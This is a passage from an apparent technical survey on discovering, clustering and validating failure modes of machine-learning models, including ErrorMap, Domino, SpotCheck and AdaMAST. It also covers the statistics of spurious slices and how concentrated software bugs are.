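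ErrorMap, the method of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, applies a similar idea to benchmark questions that several models have answered. It works as follows:

1. For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. The analyst lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting the evidence.
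3. It picks the first major error that led to the wrong answer, summarises it, and gives it a short label in its own words.
4. A language model reads a batch of up to 500 labels with their frequencies and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises them after each further batch, then reviews the final list.
5. The model assigns every label to one category, 50 labels at a time.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat within each category, for up to three layers.

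In the algebra example, the model also skipped the case in which the largest number is 9. This gap came before the incomplete final answer but did not cause it, because the case contains no solutions. The analyst noted the gap in step 2 and chose the label "Incomplete solution set", which correctly describes the missing answers.

Only the label goes on to step 4, so the grouping depends on a few words. In another example, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It assumed that the planes were in general position (no two parallel, no three sharing a line or parallel to one, no four meeting at a point) and answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorMap labelled this "Misapplication of General Position Formula" and filed it under computation errors, then formula misapplication, then spatial geometry. But the correct formula for planes in general position, (n³ + 5n + 6)/6,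 gives 130 for nine planes, so the model must also have made a mistake in the formula or the arithmetic, which the label omits.

### ErrorAtlas and the 44% figure

To build a general list of errors, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in all. The analysis took three hours and about 7,200 calls to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The resulting list, ErrorAtlas, has 17 top-level categories. The most common is "Missing Required Element", with 15.6% of the errors, followed by "Specification Misinterpretation" and "Logical Reasoning Error".

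These shares describe the pooled failures, not a typical model. Because the sample includes a tenth of each model's failures, a model that fails 60% of a dataset contributes six times as many errors as one that fails 10%. Weak models therefore influence the list most.

Some of the errors may also be faults in the test rather than the model. One question in a medical dataset was what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described what the drug is for. The reference answer also listed a dozen inactive ingredients, such as talc and titanium dioxide, so the analyst recorded "Omission of Required Ingredient List". Many people asking that question would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's reply.

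Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA (difficult science questions) and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) had little to do with reasoning, even though people use these benchmarks to measure it. Their examples are computation errors, missing elements and counting errors, which together make up 35%.

Computation errors make up half of the 44%, or 22% of all errors on the three benchmarks. ErrorAtlas defines this category to include faulty derivations as well as miscalculations. The category includes the answer about the nine planes, although assuming general position without checking looks like a failure of reasoning. If all computation errors counted as reasoning errors, the 44% would fall to about 22%. A substantial share of wrong answers on a reasoning test would still come from something other than faulty reasoning, but the exact figure depends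 on which errors count as reasoning errors.

A developer can also use the finished list to compare two versions of a model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues demonstrated this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two Google models from 2024 that are now several generations old. They analyzed each wrong answer and assigned the labels to the existing ErrorAtlas categories instead of building new ones. Pro's average score was 4.8% higher, and it made far fewer computation errors and left its reasoning incomplete less often. A buyer whose tasks involve little calculation might decide that Pro isn't worth the extra cost.

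Both models answered the same questions, so the counts in each category are directly comparable. But ErrorMap records only the first major error in each answer, so a category can grow when nothing has got worse. Suppose Flash miscalculates a result and also formats it incorrectly. ErrorMap records a computation error. If Pro calculates correctly but makes the same formatting mistake, its answer is still wrong, and ErrorMap records a formatting error. A developer who saw formatting errors rise would need to read some of the answers before concluding that Pro was worse at formatting.

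### What the validation can detect

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that a language model could place 95.2% of the sampled errors in one of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories. This is a weak test of the categories, partly because they came from the same errors. Broad categories also make high coverage easy to reach. A single category called "mistake" would cover 100% of errors, and some of the 17 are broad enough to fit almost any error.

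To check the accuracy of ErrorMap's labels, another language model judged errors that each came with two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and one drawn at random from the rest of the list. The judge picked the assigned label 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the assignments aren't arbitrary. If the judge recognised the right label in some cases and guessed in the others, it recognised the label in 84% of cases, because 84% plus half of the remaining 16% is 92%.

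But a random alternative is usually easy to reject. Suppose ErrorMap always chose the second-best of the 17 categories. A perfect judge would prefer the random alternative only when it was the best category, one time in 16, so ErrorMap would score 94% without a single correct assignment. A harder test would offer the judge the closest competing category, for example "Incorrect Identification" against "Factual Error".

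The judge also accepted 91.1% of the analyst's explanations of individual errors. Without a comparison set of deliberately wrong explanations, it is hard to tell how much of this rate reflects a tendency to agree.

To test stability, the researchers reworded the analyst's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. Of these, 45 pairs shared an underlying concept, 30 differed only in specificity, and 25 described different errors. The categories were more stable than the labels. A new run with a reworded prompt and a larger sample (15% of the failures) reproduced 88% of the original categories. A smaller model with a 5% sample reproduced only 52%, though these included eight of the ten most common.

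The researchers matched some categories loosely, such as "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error". Similar category names also don't guarantee similar counts, and a repair team needs the counts. If a quarter of the errors could get a different label when labeled again, the shares of the smaller categories could change a lot even if the list of categories stayed the same.

The closest thing to a human check on ErrorMap is a comparison with MMLU-Pro, which sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution, with one of the human categories split in two. This is encouraging, but similar totals can hide disagreements about individual errors, because an error wrongly put in a category can offset one wrongly left out.

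### Clustering the descriptions by their embeddings

Another way to form categories, which takes less compute, is to embed the texts, cluster them, and have a language model name each cluster. Nakashima and colleagues tested both approaches on eight collections of software problems that researchers had already sorted by hand. They compared TnT-LLM, the text-mining technique that ErrorMap adapts for its categories, with CLIMB, which uses embeddings and k-means.

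CLIMB was 15 to 40 times faster and 8 to 49 times cheaper. Three language models rated the resulting lists from 1 to 5. On average, TnT-LLM's lists scored about the same as the human ones, and CLIMB's scored almost a point lower, mainly because its categories overlapped. CLIMB did about as well as the humans on questions about software for fairness testing, where the wording usually shows the category. It did worse where someone had to infer the cause, for instance from a build log.

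This comparison favours TnT-LLM in one respect, because TnT-LLM summarises each item before grouping, while CLIMB embeds the raw code or bug report. An analyst model that writes down what went wrong has already done much of the inference before clustering starts. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a study of robot failures, offers a fairer test because both methods received the same written explanations. It reports that BERTopic, a standard program for clustering texts by their embeddings, did not reliably separate root causes, while language-model grouping, combined over several runs, covered every failure mode that experts had defined.

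Neither approach makes the categories easy to apply. Three language models labelled the same code errors using each list, and Nakashima and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For errors in the code's meaning, alpha for the finer categories was 0.57 with the human list, 0.44 with TnT-LLM's and 0.35 with CLIMB's. Agreement also tended to fall in deeper layers. In the largest hierarchy, TnT-LLM's, it fell from 0.47 in the top layer to 0.37 in the fourth. ErrorMap subdivides its categories in much the same way, so its most specific groups, which are the most useful for repair, may also be the least reliable.

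Unlike label-merging alone, embeddings make it easy to find *successes* that resemble a failure. Huang and colleagues cluster their combined embeddings with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. To name a group, they show a language model a few failures from its centre, plus some from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the evaluated model answered correctly. If the evaluated model fails to convert miles to kilometres but converts metres to feet correctly, seeing both questions makes the language model less likely to choose a name as broad as "cannot convert units".

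### Adding and removing a suspected cause

All of these methods produce plausible explanations, but those explanations can be wrong. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tries to test explanations by intervention. For a small group of similar problems, a language model compares wrong solutions with reference solutions and proposes up to five failure modes. The method then adds a suspected failure mode to problems the evaluated model had solved and removes it from problems the model had failed, recalculating the correct answers where necessary.

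Because modes can interact, Yang measures each one's effect with a *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here K is the number of modes, and the sum runs over every set S of the other modes. Let v(S) be the error rate when the modes in S are present, so that a harmful mode has a positive value, as in Yang's results. Suppose the error rate is 10% with neither of two modes, 40% with A, 20% with B and 60% with both. Mode A adds 30 points on its own and 40 when B is already present, so its value is the average, 0.35. Mode B adds 10 or 20 points, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.50, the full rise from 10% to 60%. With K modes there are 2ᴷ combinations to test, which is why Yang stops at five.

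In one group of elementary algebra problems, the largest value was 0.37, for calculating areas. In a group of programs with loops, it was 0.27, for updating a variable unconditionally. These values measure how much damage a mode does when it is present, not how often it occurs. A mode with a value of 0.37 that affects one problem in a hundred adds less to the error rate than one with a value of 0.10 that affects half of them.

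The intervention can also mislead. If the program inserts a faulty step into a correct solution, a wrong answer is expected and isn't evidence that the model makes this mistake unprompted. If the program removes a difficulty from a problem the model failed, the model may succeed just because the problem is easier. A stricter test would compare that result with the result of an equally large simplification that leaves the suspected cause in place.

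Yang also repeated the analysis on random subsets of each group. With 40 problems, the overlap between the lists of modes (the number shared, divided by the number that appear in either) was between 0.59 and 0.89. Two lists of five that share four modes have an overlap of 0.67. The rankings were much less stable. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 to 0.44, so two modes came out in the same order about 70% of the time. A team could use such a list to decide what to investigate, but the ranking isn't reliable enough to determine what to fix first.

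### Fixed lists and fresh ones

A team can sort its failures with an existing list, such as ErrorAtlas or MAST, or derive a new list from its own traces. A fixed list lets the team compare one set of failures with another. Suppose a team instead derives a new list each time, and counts 60 failures under "wrong date" in January, then 25 under "ignored the client's country" and 20 under "missed deadline" in June. The team can't tell from these counts whether date errors have become rarer. It would have to keep the January traces and relabel them with the June categories.

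The argument for writing a new list is that general categories rarely fit a particular system. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom also created MAST, present AdaMAST, a program that writes a new list for each agent system. AdaMAST groups its codes under three fixed headings by where a repair would go: the surrounding software, the role of one agent, or knowledge of the subject. Four language models then label traces that AdaMAST has set aside, and it revises the list if their agreement (Cohen's kappa) is below 0.75.

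The lists for six different domains had an average overlap of only 0.14 on the measure Yang uses. This suggests that most failures are specific to one system, but some of the difference may come from how the failures were named. When Cemri and colleagues mapped the codes onto a common set of broader failures, the overlap rose to 0.50. The right comparison for 0.14 would be the overlap between two lists for the *same* system, which would probably also be incomplete.

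Better evidence comes from the TRAIL traces, which experts had already annotated. With the same language models and prompts, AdaMAST's codes reached a kappa of 0.68 with the experts' labels, compared with 0.52 for TRAIL's own hand-made categories. The comparison covers only broad areas of failure, but it shows that a list written by a program can be easier to apply correctly than one written by people.

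AdaMAST's advantage over MAST in use is small so far. When a coding agent checked its own work against a list of failures, it solved 35 of 50 tasks with AdaMAST's list and 34 with MAST's. In a second test with a different agent, the figures were about 106 and 101 out of 150. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and Cemri and colleagues themselves describe fixed lists as strong baselines.

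Choosing between a fixed list of failure modes and a revisable one is harder when the system keeps changing. In one long experiment, a program repeatedly redesigned an agent system. By the 92nd round, 12 of 28 failure codes had stopped appearing, while the number of recorded failures per round had stayed roughly constant. A team with a fixed list would have seen old categories empty without learning much about the failures that replaced them. But if a team revises its list as it repairs the system, a category can also disappear because someone renamed it.

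A sensible compromise is to draft a list of failure modes from the traces first and then check it against a public list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against imposing categories before reading the traces, but it also describes a project whose own list left out the most common failures in its traces, even though public lists already had related categories.

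## Testing whether a discovered group is real

Clustering programs return groups even when the data contain none. Zhang and colleagues, for example, limited their program to between five and ten clusters of workflow failures, so its output could never show that the failures were unrelated. A plausible name for a cluster is also weak evidence that the group is real, because a person or a language model can usually find something that twenty failures have in common.

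A slice is real if the model also does badly on new inputs that share the property that defines it, while a cluster of failures is real if its members share a cause, so that one repair could fix many of them. Most of the evidence so far concerns slices.

### Random groups with high error rates

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% and its errors fall completely at random. A group of 50 inputs then contains five errors on average, but some groups contain more. The chance of ten or more, an error rate of at least 20%, is

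P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.025

where the sum runs over k from 10 to 50, and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 50. If an engineer had picked one group in advance, a 2.5% chance would be fairly good evidence of a weakness. But a program that checks 1,000 such groups will find about 25 with at least twice the average error rate, and about one with a rate of 26% or more. None of them is real.

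A small dataset can produce 1,000 candidates. A table with 14 columns, each with ten possible values, has 140 slices defined by one value and 9,100 defined by two.

The problem is worse for methods that use the errors to form the groups, because they don't choose the groups at random. An error rate of 100% in such a group, as in Domino's slice of misclassified sky photos, is no evidence of the error rate on similar inputs.

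### Fresh data, stricter cut-offs and shrinkage

Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 groups are truly weak, with an error rate of 30%, and the other 980 have the average rate of 10%. The table shows the expected results of four rules for reporting a group.

| Rule | Weak groups reported (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10 errors in 50 inputs | 19.2 | 24 |
| At least 16 errors (Bonferroni) | 8.6 | 0.02 |
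| At least 13 errors (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 15.5 | 1 |
| At least 10 errors, then at least 10 in 50 new inputs | 18.4 | 0.6 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If that chance is 5% and there are 1,000 tests, each group has to pass at the 0.005% level, which requires 16 errors. This removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than half of the weak groups.

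The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *share* of false alarms among the reported groups, here to 10%. Each group's p-value is the chance that an average group would have at least as many errors. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.1/m, and reports the first k groups. This is usually the better choice for a repair team, which can tolerate one false alarm in every ten groups it investigates.

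Testing on fresh data works best in this example, but it requires labeling about 2,150 new inputs, because about 43 groups pass the first test. The team also needs a rule for deciding which new inputs belong to each group, such as a column value or a written description. A bare list of failures can't serve as that rule.

Both corrections assume that the groups were fixed before anyone counted the errors. A program that adjusts a group's boundary to include a few more errors has in effect tested many more groups than it reports, and nobody knows how many. That number doesn't matter if only a few groups are then tested again on fresh data.

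Another remedy, *shrinkage*, pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average:

shrunk rate = (errors + k × average rate) / (group size + k)

The adjusted error rate is the rate a group would have after adding k inputs that fail at the average rate. With k = 100 and an average of 10%, three errors out of 5 become 12.4%, ten out of 50 become 13.3%, and 100 out of 500 become 18.3%. The smallest group has the highest raw rate, at 60%, but the lowest adjusted rate.

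The data can determine k. If the groups' true error rates vary around the average p with variance v, then k = p(1 − p)/v − 1. A standard deviation of 3 percentage points gives k = 99. The estimate of v is the variance of the observed rates minus the variance that chance alone would produce, which is roughly p(1 − p)/n for groups of n inputs. For groups of 50, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the observed rates vary no more than that, the estimate of v is zero, every group's estimated rate shrinks all the way to the average, and the data give no reason to think that any of the groups differ.

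Shrinkage is useful for ranking groups, but it is a poor reason to dismiss one. If a classifier misdiagnoses three of the five patients with a rare disease, the right response is to find more patients with that disease.

### Domino's planted slices

On real data nobody has a complete list of a model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and check which ones a method finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings for Domino and its rivals: 984 with ordinary photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with brain recordings. They created the weak slices in three ways:

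- making a subclass rare in the training data (1% to 10% of its class);
- making the label correlate with another feature, as pneumothorax does with chest drains;
- giving wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

A setting counted only if the trained model really was less accurate on the slice, by more than 10 percentage points.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photo settings, its first choice of name was correct or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of those with wrong labels. The paper's abstract gives 35% as the overall figure. Its top ten phrases included the right name about half the time.

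A trained model may have weaknesses that nobody planted, so a method that misses the planted slice may have found one of those instead. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the slice are random. For photos, the simulated classifier was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. Even with this large gap, Domino's mean precision@10 (the share of a group's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice) was only 0.57. It was 0.77 for X-rays and 0.70 for brain recordings. An average of 0.57 could mean that about six of the ten images were correct every time, or that nearly all were correct in some settings and hardly any in others.

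Precision@10 also doesn't measure false alarms. The benchmark scores only the returned group that best matches the planted slice. A method that returned one perfect group and four random ones would score 1.0, but an engineer would have to investigate all five.

### Missed, merged and false groups in SpotCheck

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) presents SpotCheck, a benchmark that does count false groups. It uses computer-generated images of simple shapes, and a small network has to decide whether each image contains a square. In each of 100 configurations, the researchers mislabelled every training image in one to three chosen groups, which they call blindspots. The resulting network was almost always wrong on those groups and 99% accurate on everything else, so the researchers could be confident that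 they knew all of its weaknesses.

A returned group belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blindspot. A method has found a blindspot if the groups belonging to it together cover at least 80% of the blindspot's images, so "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" together count as finding "zebras". The *discovery rate* is the share of blindspots found. The *false discovery rate* is the share of returned groups that belong to no blindspot.

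The researchers also planted blindspots in models trained on real photos, where they lowered both thresholds to 50%. The comparison included Barlow, a method based on decision trees.

| Method | Discovery rate, generated images | False discovery rate, generated images | Discovery rate, real photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
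| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method missed more than half of the blindspots in real photos, even with the easier thresholds. The methods also did worse when a model had several blindspots, and all except Spotlight did worse on narrowly defined ones. Domino's own benchmark tested models with a single planted weakness, according to Plumb and colleagues, so its results may be too optimistic for ordinary models, which probably have many.

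The low false discovery rates are less reassuring than they look, because the models were 99% accurate outside the blindspots, leaving few stray errors that could form a false group. At that accuracy, the chance that a random group of 50 has ten or more errors is about one in 14 billion, compared with one in 40 at 90% accuracy. Plumb and colleagues also left out configurations in which a method found nothing. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate on real photos, because those models may have weaknesses that nobody planted.

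Many of the misses happened because a method merged separate blindspots. If a method puts two equally large blindspots into one group, each makes up only half of it, below the 80% threshold. Both blindspots then count as missed unless other groups cover them, and the merged group counts as false even though the model fails on almost every image in it. An engineer could still learn something from such a group, but might look for a single cause when there are two.

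PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, came last of four in the tests by Yu, Zou and colleagues. Rankings can change this much partly because, as *HiBug2* notes, the field has no standard evaluation. They also depend on each method's settings. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra configurations with known answers, which someone debugging a real model doesn't have. Konforti and colleagues point out that people often choose even the number of slices by rule of thumb, though it strongly affects the slices' quality.

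### What people concluded from the slices

Once the right images have been found, an engineer still has to look at them and work out what is wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The model was a small network that recognises objects in everyday photos. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the model's errors.

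Each student looked at 12 of these 60 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw up to 20 images and wrote down one kind of photo they thought the model did badly on. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for photos resembling the description and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the same object. They found at least 15 matching photos, the minimum required, for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They then repeated the analysis with two other ways of measuring the accuracy gap.

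| Source of the images | Correct, main analysis | Correct, compared with all photos of the object | Correct, with a different CLIP search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order is the same in every column, which supports the conclusion that Domino helps, though in the main analysis only its advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Domino's figure ranges from 53% to 89%, so the study is a poor guide to how often a hypothesis based on a Domino slice will be right. About a third of the hypotheses based on random errors were also correct, so the old routine of reading a sample of mistakes is a reasonable starting point.

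The matching photos came from the same test set that the slice discovery methods had searched, so the check didn't use fully fresh data. Suppose 12 of the 40 matching photos were errors that the student had already seen, and the model was right on 80% of the other 28. Its accuracy on the whole sample would be 56%. If it was also right on 80% of typical photos, the hypothesis would count as correct, even though the model is no less accurate on that group than on typical photos. This could have inflated the results for all three sources.

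### Coherent slices with nothing wrong

Students found that their description fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot, compared with 9 in a random sample of errors. They also rated the slices easier to describe. Both methods therefore did well by the usual standard of coherence.

However, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct, so a coherent slice is not proof of a weakness. For slices from the two methods, the correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06. When the description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. With about 85 hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.27, so a modest relationship is possible.

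Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out only the failures from a group on which the model does no worse than usual. Plumb and colleagues give a similar example, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all photos, and also on 90% of 200 photos of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors could return a slice containing only the 20 misclassified photos. A viewer would correctly describe the slice as zebras with people, but wrongly conclude that the model does unusually badly on such photos, because the other 180 are missing. Johnson and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but it fits how these methods work, since they favour groups with many errors.

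Viewers often disagreed as well. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they wrote three different descriptions. The true disagreement may be higher, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. A team could make use of the disagreement by having several people describe each slice and then testing every description.

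Testing a description properly requires collecting every input that fits it, including those the model got right, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues do in GH-ESD. In a text example from Yang and colleagues, an engineer suspects that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments related to Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but SemSlicer's language model can catch them.

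Such judgements don't have to be perfect. If 80% of the selected comments really belong to the group, and the error rate is 30% inside it and 10% outside, the measured rate is 26%, which is a little low but still makes the weakness obvious. If the true rate were 15%, the weakness would be harder to spot, because the measured rate would be 14%, close to the 10% outside the group.

Johnson and colleagues' study doesn't seem to have a published replication. It covers one small network and two methods that are now at least four years old, and its participants were students rather than people who know the data well. A doctor looking at X-rays might recognise a real pattern more often than the students did. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on failure modes that a language model has named. The checks on ErrorMap, for example, used another language model as the judge.

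### How well separated are workflow failures?

Zhang and colleagues argue for repairing workflows cluster by cluster. Their argument depends on the claim that the failures form clusters, which they support with separation scores, plots, and a comparison of embedding models.

The main score is the *silhouette*. For one failure, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

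(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a clustering is the average over all failures. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation. The eight points on graph paper that introduced k-means score 0.78. Zhang and colleagues report 0.42 for failures from CE-Graph, their repair program, and 0.11 for failures from AFlow.

Data without real groups can still get a good silhouette score. For example, splitting a line of many evenly spaced points in half gives a score of about 0.63, even though there is no gap at the split. In hundreds of dimensions, structureless data usually score much closer to zero, so a score of 0.42 could be meaningful there. To find out, Zhang and colleagues would have to compare the 0.42 with the score for artificial data that have no clusters.

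Their failure signatures also have some separation built in, because of the one-hot vector for the faulty node. Suppose every message vector has length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the messages give no clue to which failures belong together. Two failures at the same node are then 1 apart, and two at different nodes are √3, or 1.73, apart. Clustering them by node gives a silhouette of (1.73 − 1)/1.73 = 0.42. The exact match with the reported score is a coincidence, but the example shows that a score this high can come from the nodes alone. An engineer could get those groups by counting failures per node, without any embeddings. (If the message vectors are much longer, the node contributes far less.)

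A simple check is to shuffle the messages among the failures while leaving the nodes in place, then cluster and score the failures again. If the score hardly changes, the messages contribute little to it.

The comparison with AFlow is also hard to interpret because the two scores describe failures of different workflows, which may have different numbers of nodes. Repeatedly repairing the largest cluster should also leave the remaining failures less clustered, so a high score for CE-Graph's failures is not evidence that the repairs worked. The Davies–Bouldin index is also better for CE-Graph (0.78 against 2.35, where lower is better), but it is calculated from the same vectors and clusters, so it adds little independent support.

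The table that the paper cites for these silhouette scores instead reports how well workflows transfer between datasets. Its caption describes CE-Graph's figures as "target projections" that still need replacing with real data. The scores may well be real measurements, but they need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

### What a t-SNE plot can hide

Zhang and colleagues also plot the failures with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close. AFlow's failures overlap, while CE-Graph's form separate clusters with labels such as "API Misuse" and "Calculation Errors".

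Earlier theoretical work showed that t-SNE displays sufficiently well-separated clusters correctly. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with almost no separation between the clusters.

The proof relies on how t-SNE measures closeness. The affinity of point i for point j is

exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

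where d is the distance between two points, σᵢ is a scale that t-SNE chooses for point i, and the sum covers all the other points. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The affinities stay the same, and so does the plot.

For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 3 apart across them, the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. A t-SNE plot can show the same two separate groups in both cases.

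t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took data from two well-separated groups in a high-dimensional space and added one point at the overall average, which destroyed the visible separation. The tangle in AFlow's plot is therefore weak evidence that its failures have no structure, and the islands in CE-Graph's plot are weak evidence that its failures have structure. A t-SNE plot is still a good way to choose which failures to read together.

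### Agreement between embedding models

Zhang and colleagues got similar groups from three embedding models. Measured against the groups from BERT, the adjusted Rand index was 0.87 for a small sentence-embedding model and 0.92 for the OpenAI model. This is good evidence that the groups don't depend on BERT's peculiarities.

Agreement among the three clusterings isn't evidence that the members of a group share a cause, because all three models embedded the same error messages. If the language model that generated those messages attributed an error to the wrong step, all three clusterings would contain the same mistake.

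A harder test would be to repeat the diagnosis with a second language model, which would read the same traces and write its own messages. The team could then check whether the same failures still end up together. The groups might score well below 0.87 for stability, because a reworded prompt led ErrorMap to describe a different error in a quarter of cases.

The most direct way to test whether a cluster's failures share a cause is to try to repair them. An engineer could design an edit using half of the cluster's failures, then try it on the other half and on failures from other clusters. If the edit fixes 70% of the unseen failures in the cluster and 10% of those outside it, the cluster's failures probably do share a cause. If it fixes 70% and 65%, the edit is a general improvement that has little to do with the cluster. Zhang and colleagues test candidate edits only on failures from the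 target cluster, so that step can't distinguish these two outcomes.

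## How concentrated failures are and which to repair first

Once a team trusts its grouping of failures, it has to choose which group to repair first. The choice matters more when the groups differ more in size. In system A, one mode caused 60 of the 100 failures. In system B, no two failures were related, so the order of repair made no difference. Most real systems are probably in between, and the longest records of how failures are distributed come from ordinary software.

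### Bugs in IBM and Windows software

Ladkin (2005) discusses Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of statistics on design errors in IBM software. Adams assumed that each defect caused problems at random times, at its own rate. Most of the benefit of fixing defects in advance came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which users ran into early in the software's life.

Adams's records of mainframe operating systems also showed that the chance of a failure on the t-th test falls in proportion to 1/t. A single defect disappears faster than that. If it causes failures at rate λ, the chance that it stays hidden for t hours is e^(−λt). The slower decline appears when the rates differ enormously. Suppose there are c defects for every factor of e (about 2.7) in the rate, from the very common to the very rare. If engineers fix each defect the first time it shows, the failure rate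 after t hours is

∫ λ × e^(−λt) × (c/λ) dλ = c/t

so a team has to test ten times as long to make failures ten times rarer.

By 2009, Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting had collected billions of reports of crashes and other errors from about a billion computers. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how the system sorts these reports into *buckets*. Ideally, each bucket holds every report caused by one bug and no others. The user's computer first labels a crash by the program, the faulty module and the position of the instruction that crashed. Microsoft's servers then apply about 500 rules, which split buckets that mix several bugs and merge buckets that contain the same bug.

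During internal tests of Office 2010, a quarter of the reports fell into less than 1% of the buckets (0.057% for Word and 0.227% for Excel). The last quarter was spread over 88% to 93% of the buckets. According to a shorter version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* in *Communications of the ACM*, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of the reports. In one program described in Microsoft's *Work Harder, Not Smarter*, five crashes and hangs made up more than 60%, so fixing them would cut the number of failures by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Faults can also be concentrated by location. *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* found that, in two releases of a major commercial system, a very small number of modules contained most of the faults discovered in operation.

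Reports become less concentrated as programmers fix the failures in the largest buckets. The 500 largest buckets held 65% of the reports for Windows Vista and 58% for its first service pack. So a ranking of failures goes out of date as repairs succeed.

Some of the long tail comes from bad sorting. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) uses the term *bucket spray* for one bug that lands in many tiny buckets, for instance because the label includes a timestamp. Such a bug can occur tens of thousands of times a day without any bucket growing large enough to attract attention. Glerum and colleagues estimate that up to 37% of PowerPoint's reports may have been in the wrong bucket, mostly because some bugs had several buckets. The biggest bugs therefore probably caused even more reports than their buckets contained. ReBucket, a Microsoft method described in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Clustering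 Duplicate Crash Reports* (2012), tries to sort crashes more accurately by measuring the similarity of their call stacks (the lists of functions that were running). Clustering failure signatures by distance uses the same idea.

A large group of crash reports can also point to the wrong component. Microsoft once received many reports of crashes in a part of Windows that records system events, and 96% of the affected computers ran the same device driver, made by another company. That driver was much less common in all other error reports, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug in its own code.

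### Bugs that fill a region of inputs

Inputs that trigger the same bug often lie next to each other. In testing experiments, the probability of failure depended on how testers chose their inputs. Researchers' explanation was that defects occupy contiguous regions, or "blobs", of the input space.

For example, suppose A's date parser swaps day and month whenever the result is a valid date. It then misreads the first 12 days of every month, except dates such as 4 April where the day and month numbers match, for a total of 132 days a year, or 36%. A tester who picks dates at random will soon notice the bug, but one who uses only month-end dates never will. One who keeps trying dates close to a known failure will overestimate how common the bug is.

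Clustering can find a contiguous group of failures only if the program uses a suitable distance measure. On a calendar grid, the failing dates form a block, but a text embedding may well put "03/04/2026", which the parser misreads, right beside "23/04/2026", which it reads correctly.

### *The Architecture of Errors*

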